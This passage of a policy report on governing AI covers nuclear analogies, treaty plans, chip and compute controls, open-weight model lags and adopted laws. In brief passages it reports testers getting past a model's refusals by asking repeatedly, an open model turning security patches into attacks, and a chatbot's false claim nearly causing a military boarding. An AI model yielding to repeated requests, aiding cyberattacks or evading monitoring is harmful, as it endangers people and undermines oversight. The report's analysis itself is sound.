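| Trager and colleagues, 2023 | Follow national rules that meet international standards | Their own government, which an international body would certify |
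| O'Keefe, 2024 | Meet safety standards and protect model weights | Their own government, with international checks |
| MAIM, 2025 | Nothing directly | Rival states, through the threat of sabotage |
| Daley, 2026 | Keep tamper-evident records of training | Their own government, with a joint secretariat |
| Whole-Lab Inspection, 2026 | Open their offices, code and logs to foreign inspectors | The American and Chinese governments |

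MAIM comes closest to what the critics describe, since companies appear in it mainly as owners of targets. But Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors include deterrence in a wider strategy that also calls for protecting chips and model weights. The other five plans all depend on rules for companies.

Individuals and organizations wrote these proposals, and governments negotiating a real agreement might remove the duties their companies disliked most. But critics who say the treaty model ignores private developers are referring to these proposals, and that criticism is mostly wrong.

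O'Keefe also answers the objection by arguing that his plan would probably work best if private companies did most frontier AI development, because governments find it harder to regulate their own projects. The Syrian case supports him. But he adds that governments must regulate their companies rigorously and in good faith, and that they may be tempted to go easy on "national champions" for security reasons. Such companies could have much the same protection from regulation as a state laboratory.

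Treaties could also make domestic AI rules easier to pass. Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that American and Chinese lawmakers seemed to be retreating from ambitious AI rules, partly because each country feared falling behind the other. In Washington, technology lobbyists had argued that strict safety rules would give China the advantage. This argument would be much weaker if each government could check that its rival's companies faced similar rules.

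This is a good reply to people who see treaties as a distraction from domestic regulation, but it applies only to rules that are costly enough to slow a company down. It could also give politicians who oppose regulation an excuse for delay, since they can always say that it must wait until China agrees. Some nuclear specialists, by contrast, want to govern AI at home first.

### Lessons from nuclear power stations

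Governments have regulated nuclear power companies for decades without needing a treaty with a rival, although criticism of the nuclear tradition usually concerns weapons diplomacy. Klyman and Piliero note that Sam Altman suggested an AI version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear power plants. The works on domestic safety that Hatz reviewed apply four parts of this tradition to AI.

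A company needs a licence from the nuclear regulator to build and run a reactor, and the regulator supervises it afterwards. Several researchers Hatz cites want a single outside body with a clear mandate to oversee AI companies. It would need deep technical expertise and would follow a system through development, testing and deployment. One proposal would have private auditors examine a company's management and security under public supervision, and a public body run the most important safety tests itself.

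The comparison is weakest where a regulator has to understand what it is licensing. Engineers design a reactor part by part, but nobody designs the internal workings of an AI model that way. The developer also holds most of the relevant information and may consider it too sensitive to share. A reactor changes little from year to year, while a developer may update a model every few weeks, so a regulator would have to decide which changes require a new licence.

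Nuclear regulation puts the burden of proof on the company, which has to show that its plant is safe enough. Akash Wasil and his colleagues call the equivalent for AI "affirmative safety." A developer would have to show that certain risks were below limits set in advance.

An invented example shows how a nuclear operator might do this. Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity supply once in 20 years on average, and its backup system fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the two failures are independent, the expected rate of losing both is:

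1/20 × 1/1,000 = 1/20,000 a year

The plant would therefore meet a limit of one such failure in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate both figures from records of similar equipment.

AI developers have no comparable records for the disasters that worry them most. Suppose a rule allowed a model to give useful help with no more than one in a million requests for a biological weapon. To show that a model complied, with 95 percent confidence, a developer would have to test it on about three million random requests without a failure. The result would still apply only to requests like those in the test. Attackers search for unusual requests that work, and they can reuse and share any they find.

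The list of risks may also be incomplete. Hatz reports that David Manheim and his co-authors stress unexpected capabilities, new opportunities for misuse and changes in how people use the technology. A limit on known risks does not cover risks that nobody thought to test for. The principle is still useful because it makes the company responsible for producing evidence. But a numerical limit could seem more precise than it is.

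Nuclear operators and airlines report accidents and near misses so that others can correct the same fault before it causes a disaster. Ortega, whose work is covered in Hatz's review, recommends that AI developers decide in advance which events they will report. Otherwise, a company could decide after an embarrassing failure that it was not a reportable event.

Incident reporting transfers fairly well to AI because it doesn't require prior agreement on how dangerous AI is. The main difficulty is that an AI developer may never hear of a failure in a customer's office or on a stranger's computer, whereas a reactor fault happens inside a building that the operator watches constantly. A useful system would therefore need reports from large business users as well as developers. It would also have to keep some details confidential, since a public description of how someone misused a model could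 help others do the same.

Nuclear liability laws often make a plant's operator pay for an accident, even if another company, such as the builder or the maker of a valve, was at fault. Lawyers call this "channelling," and it means victims do not have to work out who was at fault. These laws often limit the total that the operator must pay and require it to have insurance or a government guarantee. In another work in the review, Trout examines whether similar rules could deal with catastrophic AI accidents.

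The developer is the obvious counterpart in AI to the operator of a nuclear power station. Requiring developers to carry insurance could give insurers a reason to examine their safety measures. But a power station has one licensed operator, while several companies may share control of an AI product. One may develop the model, another adapt it for hospitals and a third run it on its servers. If the developer had to pay for all the damage, the others would have less reason to be careful.

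A cap on liability would also leave victims or taxpayers to pay for the damage above the cap. If a developer's liability stopped at $1 billion and a disaster cost $20 billion, the developer and its insurers would pay only 5 percent. The company would then have less reason to prevent the worst accidents than smaller ones. Governments accepted this compromise for nuclear power partly because they wanted the industry to exist. They would need to decide whether AI companies need the same help, since those companies have attracted enormous private investment without a cap.

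Arms control specialists deserve little credit for these lessons, but critics who equate the nuclear model with treaties leave out the part of nuclear governance that deals most directly with private firms.

### Which form of the objection survives

Treaty plans do very little for people whom AI harms in ordinary ways, such as when a bank's software rejects qualified borrowers from an ethnic minority or a shop's chatbot misleads customers about their right to a refund. These practices do not threaten a rival country, so a court or national regulator can act alone, and governments have no need to exchange promises about them or inspect each other's companies.

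When Afina and Lewis objected to an "IAEA for AI", they raised harms to vulnerable groups and warned against making essential services too dependent on AI. Plans for international agreements mostly leave out such problems on purpose. O'Keefe writes that his plan does not try to address every risk, and he would leave models without dangerous capabilities to national policy. Baker and colleagues limit their checks to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. A biased recruitment tool could easily fall outside both schemes.

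A narrow treaty can leave harms such as discrimination and deception to other laws, just as the Chemical Weapons Convention does not cover river pollution from factories. The objection becomes serious when work on a treaty takes the place of those laws.

The objection also applies to catastrophic risks, because governments may be unwilling to enforce an agreement. A country could sign one, pass a law that repeats its wording and then let its leading company judge the safety of its own models. Other countries could complain, but they could not order the company to do anything. They could cut off its supply of chips only if they controlled that supply, so they would have little leverage over the United States. A right to inspect would help only if another government was prepared to use it, and under the Chemical Weapons Convention none had done so in 28 years.

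## Can controls on scarce inputs cope with the spread of AI?

Controls on AI chips can slow a rival's largest projects, but they do little to stop an ability from spreading once a developer has released a model that has it. By late 2026, anyone could download models about as capable as the best closed models of three to seven months earlier. That delay helps people who defend computer networks, but it is far too short for defences that take years to build.

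### Why AI has no equivalent of plutonium

Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz argued against input controls in AI Frontiers in June 2025. Horowitz, a political scientist, wrote a book on how military innovations, including nuclear weapons, spread between countries, and later worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon. Kahn studies military uses of AI. Neither has worked mainly in nuclear arms control, so neither clearly counts as a nuclear-trained expert.

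Kahn and Horowitz's argument is about excludability, or how easily a supplier can withhold something. A nuclear chain reaction needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and few countries can make either. They describe the nonproliferation system as essentially an export cartel, which supplies nuclear material to some countries for energy and denies it to others that want weapons. Such a cartel works only while outsiders can't get the product elsewhere.

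Chips are the closest thing AI has to such a product, but Kahn and Horowitz expect controls on them to leak and weaken:

- Smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China.
- Chinese companies may in time learn to make comparable chips, and export controls give them a financial reason to try.
- Better algorithms let developers do more with the chips they already have.
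- If open models that trail the leaders are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, states have less need to stockpile the controlled chips.

Kahn and Horowitz also argue that AI's strategic value rises gradually. Even an old and crude nuclear weapon changes how other countries treat its owner, so getting the first one is a decisive step. AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine, whose value depends on how well a country's version works. They accept that superintelligence could be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting advantage, but they call the idea ambiguous and unproven.

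The argument about excludability overstates how tight the nuclear system was. Natural uranium is fairly common, and suppliers most closely guard the equipment for processing it, which is the part of the nuclear industry that chips resemble. That equipment spread too, as when the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons eight decades after Hiroshima, partly because every new nuclear state had to produce or obtain its own bomb material. By contrast, a developer has to train an AI model only once, and then everyone can have a copy.

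The point about strategic value supports controls on AI in some cases but not in others. If a single bomb is enough, one failure defeats the control, but when value rises gradually, a leaky control that keeps a rival some months behind is still useful. This reasoning applies to contests where being ahead is what matters. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack needs only a model that is good enough for the job, and that model is no less useful to them because a better one exists. For misuse, one failure can therefore defeat a control on AI, as it can with a bomb.

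### How far behind are open-weight models?

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is the best available measure of how long only a few companies control an ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding the first publicly available closed model that reached an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November, and it grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. Three earlier flagship models were between 71 and 130 days behind at release, with no steady trend.

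Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) have both measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cybersecurity. Epoch AI published its results in *Open-weight models*, and AISI in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave models 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated computer networks. One attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models four months older on the short tasks and almost seven months older on the 32-step attack.

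Public tests may overstate the abilities of open-weight models, because developers can prepare for the tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a longer lag on those with secret questions.

| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open-weight model | 177 days |
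| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

AISI concluded that the gap in cybersecurity was narrowing, because it had measured a gap of six to ten months for models released through most of 2025. Epoch AI's later figure is near the top of AISI's new range, which makes the trend uncertain. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tested GLM-5.2 and found that it matched closed models six months older in overall ability and four months older in cybersecurity, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. All these lags are counted from the day a closed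 model went on sale, and its developer may have had the same ability in private for some time before that.

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

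The best open-weight model comes from China, which American chip controls target, and is three months ahead of the best American one, Amazon's Ergo. American developers can buy all the chips they can afford, so access to chips alone does not determine who releases the best open-weight models. The controls may still have kept Chinese companies further behind the leading American developers of closed models than they would otherwise be. Nobody can measure by how much, because there is no Chinese AI industry without controls to compare against.

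### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Estimates of smuggling are rough. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were all H100s in one place, they could perform 10^26 operations in about three weeks, but smuggled chips are likely to be scattered among many buyers. The wide range mainly shows how little governments know about where chips go after they are sold, a gap that a chip register would fill.

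Chinese companies have also used American chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres abroad. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to stop this. BIS (2026) describes its purpose as preventing companies from using remote access to get around limits on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, explains how it works:

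- An exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, counted across all data centres that work together as one.
- Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.
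- Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion. Some American-owned buyers are exempt.

Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 that performs 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 of these chips. At 40 percent utilization, they would perform roughly 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year. A training run of 10^26 operations would take them more than ten years, so the exemption for small customers is currently too small for frontier training.

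The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works. The rule depends on what an exporter knows about a data centre's customers, and a Chinese buyer could hide its identity by using a company registered elsewhere. It does not cover data centres that use only Chinese-designed chips made without American technology.

The same rule formally removed an export control on certain AI model weights. The Biden administration created the control in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce it. The removal, which Morrison Foerster lists among many other changes, matters for the excludability argument. American export policy now concentrates on chips and access to chips, which suppliers can withhold, and leaves out the weights, which people can copy.

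### How better algorithms erode a threshold

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computing. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continues, the compute needed for a given result after t years is:

operations needed = operations needed today ÷ 6^t

The table applies this to a result that takes 10^26 operations today, and assumes H100 chips at 40 percent utilization.

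| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 |

After eight months of progress at this rate, a facility with 10,000 H100s, the size that *How to Catch a GPU* treats as detectable, could reproduce today's 10^26-operation result in 90 days. Smaller clusters, which are much harder to find, could do so soon afterwards. The exemption in the November rule would also permit more, because after two years the 750 chips that a data centre may offer to Chinese customers without a licence could reproduce the same result in about 107 days.

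These figures depend heavily on the rate of improvement. After two years, the result would still take 1.1 × 10^25 operations if the rate were threefold a year, but only 10^24 if it were tenfold. The rate may also differ between large and small training runs. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help large runs much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, one method makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. If such methods account for most of the sixfold gain, small clusters will catch up more slowly than the table shows. Companies also keep some of their best methods secret, which delays everyone else.

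There is already evidence that a threshold of 10^26 operations is too high to catch most leading models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures on the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) to help companies agree on common limits. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new standards of performance, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. An agreement that required governments to declare every run above that threshold would have missed these models.

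In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for most proposed international agreements that rely on checking compute. One such plan would let researchers publish better algorithms freely, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. Another contributor replied that Anthropic's most capable models probably did exceed 10^26 operations. That is a guess, but if it is right, the threshold would still catch a few models at the very top.

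IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic had called 10^26 FLOPs a starting point for regulation and has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. At sixfold a year, a tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of progress, after which regulators would have to lower the threshold again. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. A fixed threshold therefore falls hardest on developers who use compute inefficiently and may miss a more capable model from an efficient developer.

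### What controls can still do

Defenders of input controls can stop trying to prevent diffusion and try to control only the first developers to reach each new level of ability. Those developers generally need far more compute than those who later repeat their work. Klyman and Piliero, who otherwise criticize the nuclear analogy, accept that chip controls could limit who builds the most advanced models, and note that the United States and China hold more than two-thirds of the world's compute. This approach works only if the leading developers keep their models' weights secret.

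Limiting access to scarce inputs also creates resentment. Hatz reports that plans based on a club of advanced states could deepen the divide between countries. Critics have long made the same complaint about the nuclear system. Countries outside the club would have more reason to build their own chips, so the controls would delay the spread of AI for less time.

Kahn and Horowitz agree that export controls give governments some time, and ask what they would do with it. One answer for cybersecurity, from AISI, is that while only closed models have the strongest hacking abilities, defenders can use them to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar models without safeguards. But attackers can also learn from the repairs. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks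 for about $1,000 each. Defenders may therefore have only days to install a repair, even if they had months to find the flaw.

Some governments already seem to be planning for the spread of AI. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urged organizations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets this as an admission that nobody can now restrict powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users.

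A threshold that falls every year would keep pace with better algorithms, but it would also cover smaller training runs each year. If it fell sixfold a year from 10^26 operations, after two years it would cover 90-day runs on about 900 chips. Inspectors would have to watch many more organizations, most of them harmless, in buildings that satellites might not pick out. Anthropic proposes instead to judge finished models by their abilities and how well they can evade monitoring, and to consider how much of the research on new systems is done by AI. Inspectors couldn't use such tests to choose which data centres to visit, however, so regulators would still need some measure of compute to find the developers.

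Governments could also control the computing power used to run models after training. The November rule already does this to some extent, because it limits access to chips whatever the customer does with them. A country that wants AI agents to do the work of a million researchers or hackers needs a great many chips, even if it got the model for free. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before, so limits on running models also weaken over time.

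Controls on scarce inputs would hardly affect a single attacker. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer hardware caught up with frontier models within a year.

### How much time, and against which risks?

When companies keep their best models closed, they delay misuse by criminals and terrorists. Input controls add little to that delay, which the evidence suggests is roughly three to seven months, perhaps up to ten. A delay of that length helps in cybersecurity, because defenders can act within weeks if they have access to the best models. It helps much less against biological weapons, because new vaccines, stronger hospitals and laws on the sale of synthetic DNA can take years. Longer protection would require governments to restrict the release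 of dangerous model weights, which has little to do with scarce inputs.

Controls are more promising against a rival state, because they limit how many large models it can train and how many copies it can run. Even partial success helps here, as Kahn and Horowitz's own point about gradual value implies. The size of the effect is unknown, and it will shrink if China learns to make enough good chips.

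Input controls would help most against the danger that worries supporters of an AI treaty, which is that somebody builds a system too powerful to control. The first such system would probably need a very large cluster, which inspectors could find during training. At sixfold progress a year, other developers could repeat the work on a cluster of under 1,000 chips about two years later. The controls could therefore gain at most about two years, and only if nobody stole or published the weights in that time.

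## Which rules have governments adopted, and how much do they owe to the nuclear model?

Governments have taken most of their AI rules from product safety law, human rights law and the regulation of companies. By December 2026, none of the main instruments had created an inspectorate like the IAEA or limited how capable an AI system may be. The measure that comes closest to borrowing from the nuclear model is a warning channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026, and it is much looser than the treaties that critics complain about.

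| Instrument | Whom it binds | Enforcement | Legal tradition | Nuclear element |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act**, 2024, amended 2026 | Companies that sell or use AI in the EU | Fines | Product safety | Names nuclear weapons as a danger |
| **US Executive Order 14110**, 2023–2025 | Large developers and owners of large clusters | Compulsory reports, until revocation | Emergency powers over industry | Gave the Department of Energy a role in testing |
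| **California's SB 53**, 2025 | Frontier developers | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Transparency and whistleblower law | Names nuclear weapons as a danger |
| **New York's RAISE Act**, 2025 | Large frontier developers | Penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations | Transparency law | Names nuclear weapons as a danger |
| **Council of Europe convention**, 2024 | States that ratify it | Reports to other members, no penalties | Human rights | None known |
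| **White House Accord**, September 2026 | Six companies, by their own promise | None | Voluntary commitments | None known |
| **US-China dialogue and incident channel**, September 2026 | Two governments, politically but not legally | None | Confidence-building | Resembles Cold War hotlines |
| **Geneva decision on autonomous weapons**, November 2026 | States, which must now draft rules | None yet | Humanitarian law and arms control | A nuclear-trained diplomat chaired early talks |

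The European, Californian and New York laws mention nuclear weapons because a criminal might build one with an AI model's help. That risk is a reason to regulate AI, but it does not mean the laws are based on how nuclear weapons are governed.

### Laws for companies

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years before Sam Altman cited the IAEA in the Senate. The Commission based it on the EU's rules for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. A company that makes a "high-risk" system, such as software that ranks job applicants, must assess the risks, document the design and confirm that the system meets the law's requirements before selling it. National authorities can order a dangerous system off the market. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which arms controllers usually care about most.

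EU legislators added duties for general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), this postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. From December 2, 2026, it also bans AI apps that produce fake nude images of people. When the Commission proposed the delay, it said that the technical standards companies needed were not ready and that it wanted to lower the cost of compliance. It did not suggest waiting for an international treaty.

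President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had a more military legal basis. Its reporting duties were based on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Developers had to tell the government about their largest training runs, their safety tests and how they protected model weights. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules for regular reports in September 2024, but had not finished them when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

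The order also directed the Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, to develop tests of whether a model could help create nuclear, chemical or biological dangers. This is a documented role for nuclear specialists in domestic AI policy, but their job was to assess what information about weapons a model could provide, which did not require a treaty.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, came into force in January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report such dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but requires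 incident reports within 72 hours. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

SB 53 grew out of a report that Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned from academic experts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) took its main historical lessons from the internet, tobacco and the energy industry. It also used nuclear weapons to illustrate that people can foresee a great harm before it happens. Despite this nuclear analogy, the institutions California chose were a public register of company promises and a state prosecutor.

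### Promises to the White House

The federal government has since preferred voluntary arrangements. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on what his administration calls "super intelligence", its name for all AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes promises about internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

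The accord had no dates until December 3, when the government's AI task force met the companies. According to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), each company now has until December 31 to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor, but faces no penalty for missing the deadline. Companies varied widely in how well they kept their 2023 promises to the White House, and did worst on protecting model weights.

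Internal controls, outside auditors and responsible boards are the standard tools of American financial regulation. Jay Clayton, who heads the task force and is now director of national intelligence, used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market. His background may explain some of the resemblance, though no public document traces the accord to securities law. There is even less to connect it with nuclear inspections, since the companies choose their own auditors.

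Two other federal measures concern companies. Wiley's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* describes a 2026 order that lets the government examine some advanced models before release, under a voluntary framework meant to strengthen cybersecurity. On December 3 the Justice Department announced guidance for prosecutors who assess how well companies that develop, deploy or use AI comply with the law. EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that officials highlighted controls on AI agents, monitoring of a system's effects and independent testing. The guidance does not require these measures, but a company under investigation would have good reason to show that it had taken them.

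### Agreements between governments

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Unlike most of the other instruments, it is a treaty between states. Countries that join promise that AI systems will respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their use. These duties apply directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each government may either apply the convention's rules or deal with the risks in some other way. The convention excludes national defence and does not require governments to apply it to activities that protect national security. It shows that a treaty can focus on states and be weak on private companies even when arms control experts did not shape it.

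The UN is a more direct test, because Secretary-General António Guterres had publicly favoured an agency inspired by the IAEA. His advisory body's final report, published in September 2024, discussed an international AI agency but did not recommend creating one yet. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue on AI governance, neither of which can carry out inspections. This outcome is closer to the IPCC-style body that Yasmin Afina and the arms control expert Patricia Lewis had suggested in 2023 than to the agency Guterres favoured.

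On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human action. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026), experts have two years to draw up a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

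These talks belong to a branch of arms control that grew out of the laws of war. They take place under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Amandeep Singh Gill, a nuclear-trained disarmament diplomat who later became Guterres's technology envoy, had a documented influence on them. He chaired the expert group in 2017 and 2018, when it worked out a first set of guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. The talks concerned the conduct of armed forces, so the emphasis on states was reasonable.

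### What Trump and Xi agreed

The incident channel began as a proposal by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who met Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20, 2026, and suggested that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent came from finance, not arms control. The United States kept its chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026), so the dialogue began among trade officials rather than with China's arms control diplomats.

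Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. Their governments then announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The next exchange was due "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese text, according to quotations in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the term in the Chinese text was still AI. If the two governments cannot agree on a name for the technology, they may also find it hard to agree on what counts as an incident.

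Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the channel is a confidence-building measure rather than arms control, and compares it with Cold War practice. The channel does not restrain either country's AI development and has no means of verification or enforcement. China's account of the meeting also included the statement that AI must remain under human control, which Lonergan sees as an echo of the two countries' 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons.

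The nuclear precedents were more specific. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and a 1971 agreement gave officials some idea of when to use it. Each side promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorized incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon, and of unidentified objects on its missile warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war. For AI, neither government has said publicly which incidents would justify an alert.

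An incident earlier in 2026 shows why this is difficult. American forces nearly intercepted a Chinese vessel in the Middle East after an intelligence report wrongly suggested it was carrying materials for a nuclear weapons programme, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). Armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked again and found that a chatbot had supplied the false claim. A duty to report AI incidents would not have helped while the Americans still believed the claim, but a quick way for China to ask what the aircraft were doing might have.

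On November 10, Bessent said the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in control, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, the November talks had not yet taken place, and public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out.

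Edward Geist, the Federation of American Scientists and other nuclear specialists had for years recommended confidence-building measures like this channel. Decades of experience with hotlines probably made the idea easy for officials to accept. But hotlines are so familiar that a treasury secretary could think of one without asking a nuclear expert, and no published record shows whom Bessent consulted.

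### Where compute thresholds came from

Compute thresholds are the best test of the effect claim, because they appear both in plans for treaties and in domestic law.

| Law | Threshold in training operations | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| **Executive Order 14110** | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer reports to the government |
| **EU AI Act** | 10^25 | The law presumes "systemic risk" and adds duties |
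| **SB 53** | 10^26 | Transparency duties apply, with more for companies whose revenue exceeds $500 million |
| **RAISE Act** | 10^26 | Safety plans and incident reports for large developers |

A developer running H100 chips at 40 percent utilization for 90 days would need about 3,200 of them to reach the EU threshold and about 32,000 to reach the main threshold in the American executive order. The order's biological threshold would take only about 32 chips, evidently because its drafters thought that a small model trained on genetic data could be dangerous.

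The idea developed among machine-learning and AI governance researchers. By 2020, experiments had shown that language models improve fairly predictably as developers use more compute. Developers could therefore calculate a model's compute before finishing it and use that figure as a rough sign of its ability. In the spring of 2023, Yonadav Shavit and Mauricio Baker used compute in their plans for verifying treaties, and OpenAI's founders suggested it as a possible trigger for oversight by an international agency.

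In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, took the step toward domestic law by proposing safety standards for developers. It discussed a compute threshold as a simple way to decide which models to cover, and gave 10^26 operations as an example. According to Hatz's bibliography, its authors include Jade Leung, who had advised Baker on his nuclear study, and Cullen O'Keefe, who later wrote "Chips for Peace". So the same small group was working on thresholds for companies and on lessons from nuclear treaties. This overlap is the closest thing to a documented link between the nuclear literature and the laws, but it does not show that the group took the threshold from nuclear practice.

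The executive order adopted 10^26 three months later without explanation. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then the leading model, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the order would have covered the next generation of models but not those already on sale. European negotiators chose 10^25 that December, which was low enough to include GPT-4. They also let the Commission change the figure, or designate a model below it after considering other evidence, such as how many business users it has.

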